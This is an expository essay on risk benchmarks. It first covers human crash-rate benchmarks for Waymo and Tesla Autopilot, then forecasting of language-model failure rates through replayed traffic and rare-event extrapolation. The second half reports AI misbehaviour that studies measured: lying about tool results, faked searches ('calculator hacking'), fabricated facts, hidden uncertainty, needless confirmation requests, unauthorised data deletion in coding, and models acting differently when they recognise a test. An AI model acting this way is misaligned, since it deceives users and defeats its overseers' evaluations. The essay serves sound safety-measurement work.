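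Crash rates vary with the time of day about as much as with the type of road. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, studied surface streets in the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Only about 1.5 per cent of human mileage falls in those hours, so they have little effect on the human average. A fleet that works late drives a larger share of its miles in those hours, much as the delivery van drives through more night rain in use than in its tests.

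### A benchmark for the same streets

Chen and colleagues calculate a "dynamic benchmark", which is the human crash rate reweighted to the map cells where Waymo's cars drive. They took the human crashes from police records for 2022 and the human mileage from government traffic data. They based the weights on 21.9 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2024. The table gives the benchmark divided by the ordinary county average.

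| Crash outcome | San Francisco | Phoenix (Maricopa County) | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployed | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The adjustment raises the human crash rate by 10 to 47 per cent in San Francisco and by 12 to 20 per cent in Phoenix. In Los Angeles, its effect ranges from a 7 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase. The rate mostly rises because Waymo's cars drive more in commercial districts, while people drive more in residential areas. In San Francisco, the rate of police-reported crashes rises from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The figures for deaths are based on few crashes, and their 90 per cent confidence intervals include 1 in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

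These factors changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the factor was below 1. It rose above 1 as the cars began to serve busier parts of the city. Around Phoenix, the factor for police-reported crashes was 1.01 for an early fleet that drove only in the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for a later fleet that also served the city centre. If Waymo's own crash rate had stayed constant during such an expansion, a comparison with the county average would have shown no progress, even though the cars had moved to streets where crashes were more common.

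The calculation changes only the human crash rate. It does not predict how often Waymo's cars would crash on the streets where most people drive. That prediction would require weighting Waymo's crash rate in each cell by human mileage, and there are too few crashes to estimate those rates. The rates and mileage on Waymo's safety website imply that its fleet had been in only about 180 injury crashes in total by June 2026.

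### Late nights and weekends

Chen and colleagues separately adjusted for time of day, but only in San Francisco, where they had 2016 data on human mileage for five periods of the day. Waymo's cars did 40.5 per cent of their driving between 6.30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 per cent for human drivers. The adjustment raised the benchmark by 7 per cent for police-reported crashes and by 16 per cent for crashes with an airbag deployment. It lowered the benchmark for fatal crashes by 2 per cent, well within the margin of error.

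Those periods are coarse, since one of them includes both dinner time and the hour when the bars close. Chen and colleagues warn that coarse categories can pull the benchmark back towards the unadjusted average. They also had to treat place and time separately, which can miss part of their combined effect. Suppose people drive equal miles in the city centre by day, the centre by night, the suburbs by day and the suburbs by night. The crash rate is 4 in the centre at night and 1 otherwise, so the human average is 1.75. A fleet does 60 per cent of its driving in the centre at night, 15 per cent in the centre by day, 15 per cent in the suburbs at night and 10 per cent in the suburbs by day. Its benchmark is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, or 1.6 times the human average. Separate adjustments for place and time would each give a factor of 1.21, and multiplying them would give only 1.47.

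In their 2026 study of hours and days, Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for place and time together, using detailed traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic data company. They used 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Human drivers with the same mix of places, days and hours as Waymo's cars would be in crashes 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population of human drivers.

The hours after midnight explain only part of this increase. According to Waymo, the overnight share of driving is about four times as large for its fleet as for people, which would be about 6 per cent for the fleet and 1.5 per cent for people. If the overnight crash rate is four times the average, this difference alone raises the benchmark by about 14 per cent. The rest has to come from evenings, weekends and riskier locations.

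Compared with the adjusted benchmark, Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, 86 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment and 90 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still have been between 69 and 75 per cent. The 82 per cent reduction amounts to 359 fewer injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

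Human crash rates are high at night partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. A 2 a.m. benchmark includes the effect of those drivers, so a rate five times the average does not mean that the streets are five times as hard for a computer. Drunk drivers do also endanger the cars around them, including Waymo's. The benchmark is appropriate for judging whether Waymo's cars crash less often than the drivers they replace, but it is too lenient a test of whether they drive better than a sober person would.

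Answering the second question properly would require knowing how many miles sober drivers travel, which nobody records separately. In their freeway study, Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash about two-thirds as often as the whole population. Compared with those drivers, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 73 per cent. It would be even smaller if the gap between sober drivers and the average is wider at night, which seems likely.

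### Tesla's Autopilot and freeway driving

Adjusting for the mix of driving can also weaken a manufacturer's claim. In 2018, Tesla began to publish quarterly crash rates for its cars, including one for driving with Autopilot and another for driving with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Autopilot steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Between mid-2018 and early 2021, the rate with Autopilot was on average 43 per cent lower than the other. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, found that adjusting for road type reduced the difference to 10 per cent.

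Tesla did not publish mileage by road type, so Goodall took it from a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Drivers did 93 per cent of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which he treated as freeways, but only 30 per cent of their other miles. For the difference in risk, he used a national study that had recorded about 3,500 drivers in their own cars. They crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them, and did 28 per cent of their driving on freeways. If $r$ is a published crash rate and $f$ the share of its miles on freeways, the adjusted rate is

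$$r_{\text{adj}}=r\,\frac{0.28+0.72\times2.01}{f+(1-f)\times2.01}.$$

In the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate with active safety features alone barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because the mix of driving was already close to the national one. In two of the eleven quarters, the adjusted rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

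The remaining 10 per cent depends on the ratio of 2.01 and would disappear if the ratio were 2.33. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found ratios of 1.7 to 2.8 for injury crashes in five urban areas. Across that range, the result would vary from a crash rate 20 per cent lower with Autopilot to one 14 per cent higher. This is only a rough test, because injury crashes are not the same as the crashes Tesla counts, but it suggests that the published data are not enough to determine whether Autopilot reduced crashes, even though road type could account for most of the claimed benefit.

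Goodall then adjusted for the age of the drivers. People aged 16 to 24, who have by far the highest crash rate, make up 12 per cent of licensed drivers but only 0.7 per cent of Tesla owners in the survey he used. Reweighting to the national mix of ages raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 per cent. He used the same mix of ages for both kinds of driving, so the 10 per cent difference between them did not change. The adjustment matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, which Goodall did not attempt because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

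Even within one road type, Autopilot may handle the easier stretches, because drivers often switch it off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway. Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot if the driver switched it off less than five seconds before the impact, but this corrects only part of the difference. The MIT data came largely from the Boston area in early 2018, and drivers' habits may have changed since. Tesla changed its reporting categories in mid-2021, so Goodall could not extend the comparison.

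### Carrying a crash rate to a new city

Waymo has now driven enough in several cities to show how its crash rate varies. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The human rates in the table are adjusted for place but not for time of day, and they exclude freeways.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
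|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human benchmark for injury crashes is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's highest city rate is only 1.7 times its lowest. Los Angeles has Waymo's highest rate but the second-lowest human benchmark. Scaling Waymo's Phoenix rate by the ratio of the human rates would predict about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, nearly three times the actual rate.

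The overall difference of 82 per cent depends on the mix of cities, because Waymo (2025) weights each city's results by mileage. If each city's rates stayed the same, the difference would be 65 per cent with the whole fleet in Los Angeles and 90 per cent with it in San Francisco. The actual mix has changed much less. At the end of 2025, Phoenix accounted for 40 per cent of the published mileage and Los Angeles for 22 per cent, according to an earlier version of Waymo's figures. By June 2026, the shares were 34 and 25 per cent, and Atlanta had been added. At the June rates, this change in the mix raises Waymo's overall rate by about 2 per cent and the human benchmark by about 4 per cent.

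An insurer has a harder problem, because it must set a price before a fleet has driven in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tries to apply Waymo's crash record to Miami, Boston and Denver. Jang uses data on 648 crashes of any severity in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles.

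The starting point is credibility theory, a standard insurance method that estimates a city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own rate and the average for all cities. The city's own rate gets more weight if vehicles have driven more miles there. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, but vehicles drove few miles there, so its own rate gets a weight of only 0.12. The average for all four cities is 5.59, so the estimate for Austin is about 6.1.

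A new city has no record, so Jang gives more weight to cities that resemble it. A neural network learns the resemblance from road layouts, population, land use and human crash records. By this measure, Boston is most like San Francisco, and Denver is most like Austin and Phoenix. The table gives the forecasts.

| New city | Median forecast (crashes per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
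| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

The upper limit for Denver is about 19 times the lower limit, and Miami's is about 250 times its lower limit. An insurer could hardly set a price from ranges this wide without adding a large margin.

The medians are also surprisingly low. All three are less than half the rate in Phoenix, which was the lowest of the four cities at 2.90. This is probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In Jang's model, the version involved in about 99 per cent of the crashes multiplies the rate by about 6. Including that factor would give medians of roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver, much closer to Waymo's record elsewhere.

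Jang tested the method by leaving out each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Predictions using the learned similarities between cities were no better than those treating all cities as equally similar, but both were far better than predictions assuming a single crash rate everywhere. Simulations suggested that it would take about twelve cities to reliably detect any advantage of the learned similarities over a simpler measure of similarity.

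The mileage is also uncertain, because Jang had no city totals for those eleven months. The estimate splits the 116 million miles in proportion to each city's share of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025, which gives Phoenix 40 per cent and Austin 6 per cent. But in the first half of 2026, Phoenix had only 26 per cent of the four cities' new miles and Austin had 11 per cent. If those shares had applied to those eleven months, the crash rates would run from about 4.5 in Phoenix to 7.0 in San Francisco, instead of from 2.9 in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Much of the apparent difference between cities may therefore come from how the miles were allocated.

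Crash reports also differ from insurance claims because they include every reportable crash regardless of fault. Jang notes that Waymo's liability claims are roughly a tenth as frequent. An insurer could use the same method with its own claims, but it would still have to judge how well data from four cities represent a fifth.

### Missing mileage and outside checks

American regulators require companies to report crashes of self-driving cars but not the miles the cars drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo is the only operator they know of that has published both its crashes and its miles by map cell. Without the miles, nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other fleets, let alone reweight it.

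When researchers lack mileage data, they sometimes use "induced exposure". They pick a type of crash that the technology should not affect, such as being hit from behind, and use the number of those crashes as a substitute for miles. Scanlon and colleagues doubt that this would work for self-driving cars, because the technology controls everything the car does. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from outside Waymo, supports their doubt. It found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than they hit human drivers' cars. Using those crashes to measure driving would therefore understate Waymo's mileage by 40 per cent and make its other crash rates look two-thirds higher than they are.

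Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower.

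IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there and would have had about two crashes at the average human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35 per cent lower. If the human rate there was a plain average for the whole city, multiplying it by the factor of 1.38 from Chen and colleagues would make Waymo's rate about 53 per cent lower.

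The IIHS data also show why a share of crashes cannot replace a crash rate. Electrek remarked that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, even though Waymo's sensors do not need daylight. A fleet that does a much larger share of its driving at night would show this pattern even if darkness had no effect on its crash rate.

The authors' employers and the available data both affect how far outsiders can check these results.

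| Study | Authors' employer | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Waymo | Public crash and traffic records, and Waymo's miles by map cell |
| Scanlon and colleagues, on hours and days | Waymo | Public crash records; Waymo's downloads do not list its miles by hour |
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | Federal crash reports; the mileage comes from Waymo |
| Goodall | Virginia Transportation Research Council | His data are online; Tesla gave no separate totals for crashes and miles |

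A company that chooses its own strata could in principle try several adjustments and publish the most flattering one. Scanlon and colleagues, in their paper on scientific consensus, recommend publishing benchmarks before the results are in, so that critics can object to the method without knowing whom it favours.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes in its account of the IIHS study that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82 per cent. Empty cars therefore probably do not explain most of the difference.

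Adjusting for weather is harder because nobody has the necessary data on human mileage by weather. Chen and colleagues report that Waymo's cars do not operate in fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds, while the human benchmark includes crashes in all weather. Such conditions are uncommon in the cities they studied, so the resulting bias is probably small, but it could be much larger in a city with long winters.

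Fatal crashes are too rare for any of these adjustments to help much yet. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that showing a 25 per cent lower rate of fatal crashes on freeways would take 8.4 to 21.4 billion miles, depending on the city. Showing even a 75 per cent reduction would take at least 700 million freeway miles, more than twice what Waymo's driverless cars have driven on all roads.

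## Language model failure rates on replayed user traffic

Companies that run chatbots can test a new model on recorded conversations before releasing it, as developers of self-driving cars test software on recorded drives. A replayed drive is realistic only if the simulator models how other road users would react, but a tester can grade a chatbot's next reply without predicting how the user would respond. Each episode is a single turn of a conversation. It starts from everything up to and including the user's latest message, and the policy is the language model that writes the reply. A grader, usually another language model with written instructions, decides whether the reply contains a given kind of misbehaviour. The safety cost is 1 if it does and 0 if not, so the expected cost is the share of replies with that misbehaviour. These shares are mostly far below 1 per cent, so OpenAI expresses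 them per 100,000 turns.

### Prompts chosen to be difficult

Developers often choose hard prompts for safety tests. One of OpenAI's test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), says that error rates on such prompts are not representative of average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports error rates on both hard prompts and average traffic for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

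| Misbehaviour | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Rate in ChatGPT traffic (per 100,000 turns) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single correction factor would convert the difficult-prompt column into the traffic column, because harassment looks like the worst problem on the difficult prompts but sexual content is more common in traffic. Importance weights would not help much either. A prompt's chance of entering the set depends on how an older model replied to it, and prompts that the older model always handled well have no chance. If the new model fails on some of them, weighting can't account for those failures because the set doesn't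 include those prompts. Difficult prompts are still useful for checking how a model behaves in severe situations that are rare in ordinary traffic.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose an alternative that they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample user turns uniformly from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that turn and discard the rest.
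2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that resembles the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and record the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

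The forecast for one kind of misbehaviour is

$$r(X\to Y)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_Y}\big[P(\text{the grader flags } X\text{'s reply to } h)\big]$$

where $X$ is the new model, $Y$ the current one, $h$ a conversation up to the user's latest message, and $D_Y$ the distribution of such conversations while $Y$ is in service. The rate after release, $r(X)$, is the same average over $D_X$. The delivery van kept its software and changed its mix of trips. Here the software changes, and the forecast assumes that the mix stays the same.

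The old model still influences the result because it wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation. A new model that refuses less often might lead users into conversations that the old one would have cut short. But in preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

They used about 1.3 million conversations with four reasoning models from August 2025 to March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

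GPT-5 graded the replies. At such low rates, even a good grader's false alarms matter. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 per 100,000 to the measured rate, which is similar to the whole rate for several kinds of misbehaviour. Using the same grader before and after release makes the forecast and the outcome comparable, but both could still differ from the true rate.

The data come only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. If the excluded traffic made up a tenth of all turns and had ten times the reported failure rate, the overall rate would be 1.9 times the reported one.

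### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind even though they came after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

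The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three changes of model, the rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases that allowed a comparison with difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, because none of the four models gave an unsafe reply to those prompts while the rate in traffic rose, fell and rose again. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

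The sizes of the rates were harder to predict. The table gives GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 turns for eight of the 20 kinds, and the sum for all 20.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
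| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Sum of all 20 kinds | 1,206 | 1,222 | 1,444 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behaviour had the largest error and was 21 times too low. The simulation predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

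A simpler forecast assumes that the new model will have the same rates as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score, which measured how surprising the observed counts would be under each forecast, was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether it was better). The blind forecasts had originally appeared slightly better than the simple one, though not significantly, because the previous rate of fabricated facts had been wrongly transcribed as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the error.

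They also compared the simulation with the forecast of no change by how much each rate had changed. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. Large changes probably matter most to a developer, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change. The comparison also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for all 11 kinds in the first group.

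If every flag has a cost of 1, the expected cost per turn is the sum of the flag rates. The simulation predicted 0.0122 and the previous model's rates gave 0.0121, but the observed cost was 0.0144. With a budget of 0.013, the model would have passed under either forecast and then exceeded the budget.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction across three releases and all 20 kinds of failure.

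### Changed prompts and imperfect tools

A forecast can be wrong because users send different prompts after the release, or because the simulation does not reproduce the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives $r(X\to X)$, and the full error becomes a product:

$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to Y)}=\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X\to Y)}.$$

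The ratio $r(X)/r(X\to X)$ measures how faithful the simulated environment is, because it compares live and replayed replies to the same mix of conversations. The ratio $r(X\to X)/r(X\to Y)$ measures the effect of the change in prompts, because it compares two mixes in the same environment.

With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem, because whether a model misuses its browser can depend on what the browser returns, and web pages and files change between the original conversation and the replay. Reweighting the prompts would not correct this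 mismatch, because it is a change in the dynamics.

An error of 2.5 times is still large for a budget, since a developer would need a forecast below 40 per cent of the limit to allow for it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new version could book flights, for example, users would start making requests that the old conversations do not contain.

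The mix also changes while one model is in service. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the weekly rate varied more during a model's time in service than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions and other settings. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

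Coding agents make the tool problem much harder, because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. An unreleased model cannot safely repeat those commands on live systems because it might delete real data. In an experiment with about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model produce the tools' responses. They gave it the original tool responses, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to network services.

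To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of each task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They had refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a different judge might still find clues that a task was simulated.

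### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the deployment simulation study, sampled about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer models rewrite the final reply, and compared the graded results with rates in ChatGPT traffic.

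The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly informative. In Williams and colleagues' three-model comparison, predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate in 64 per cent of comparisons. Replaying WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use. But 5 per cent of the predictions by Sheahan and Carroll were off by a factor of more than 11.

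The method's errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour as for the others. The paper associates these six, which include lying about tool results, promising to work in the background, and calculator hacking, with agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. A few very low rates may dominate the 37-fold figure, because the average error for all dishonest behaviour, which includes these six kinds, was only 3.6 times. A weakness here is still unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent were only a greeting.

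An outside researcher usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. When the grader could not see it, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt.

Public conversations may be better for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97), even though the mixes of conversations had almost nothing in common. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may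 reflect a general tendency that also affects serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. In either case, a change of mix can alter every model's failure rate without changing their order.

### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

OpenAI estimates that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. If users then hold 100 million conversations, it will occur about ten times.

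*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small set of test prompts to a much larger number. A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the failure. A tester can sample many replies, or read the probability of a particular reply directly from the model, to distinguish a prompt that fails once in a thousand tries from one that fails once in a million, even though a single reply to each would probably look safe.

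Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for the riskiest prompts, it often follows

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx k\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.000045 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.00034. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 10 to 8, and it keeps falling by a fifth with each tenfold increase in $n$. For one prompt in 100,000 it is about 5.1, which corresponds to a failure probability of 0.006. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails about that often, though the test never contained such a prompt.

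The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a particular harmful reply among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Fitting a standard bell-shaped curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ones gave predictions that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

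At least one failure across many prompts can be likely even when no single prompt is very risky. If 500,000 prompts each have a failure probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure is over 99 per cent. Jones and colleagues also estimate this total risk, by combining measured and extrapolated probabilities.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, and their method cannot extrapolate to a different mix of episodes, only to a larger number of them. If users find a new way around a model's refusals after release, the ten riskiest prompts in the test may be a poor guide to the riskiest ones in use. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would catch such changes sooner. A search for failures could find the new prompts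 earlier, but would not measure how often people use them.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI continued to publish forecasts, but it reported in the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. It promised to make such comparisons a priority.

In the card's check of the simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonest behaviour. This check covers errors in the environment but not changes in the prompts. OpenAI forecast that with the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of turns and harmful replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. It compared two simulations on the same conversations, rather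 than a simulation with live traffic, so that some of the simulation's errors would cancel out.

The closest thing to a comparison with the outcome comes from coding by OpenAI's own staff. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data in cloud storage without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found increases similar in size to those predicted. This is encouraging but a weaker test than the one for GPT-5.4, because some of the replayed tasks came from internal use of a near-final version of the new model.

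OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and in 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about internal risk, since outside users have a different mix of tasks. The card's section on deployment simulation does not compare the earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol with the actual outcomes.

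### Models that recognise a test

A test can use exactly the right mix of prompts and still give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one reply in 1,000 normally, but in only one in 10,000 when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is 0.0001. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is

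$$0.05\times0.0001+0.95\times0.001\approx0.00096,$$

almost ten times as high. Reweighting the prompts cannot correct this, because the test contains no example of the model's normal behaviour on any prompt. The error can also go the other way. A model may act carelessly because its reasoning treats a realistic test as a harmless exercise.

Artificial tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled 99 to 100 per cent of the standard-test records as tests, apparently because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones.

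This shows what the model can detect when asked, but not how often recognition affects its behaviour. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched its reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test. They found such statements in 27 per cent of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend), 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 0.007 per cent of replayed ones.

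The advantage of replayed traffic may be smaller for coding agents. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the simulation was unrealistic. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which a judge compared real and simulated versions and picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time. When OpenAI excluded all tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, GPT-6 Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This exclusion removes the stratum of tasks that a model recognised as tests, but it works only if the model writes down that it recognised them.

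The effect could be large in principle. The 9.6 per cent amounts to about 5,200 tasks. If GPT-6 Astra would have misbehaved seriously in 1 per cent of those in real use, the total would rise from 34 to about 86. That rate is about 16 times the measured average, so the model would have to behave much worse in real use than in tests.

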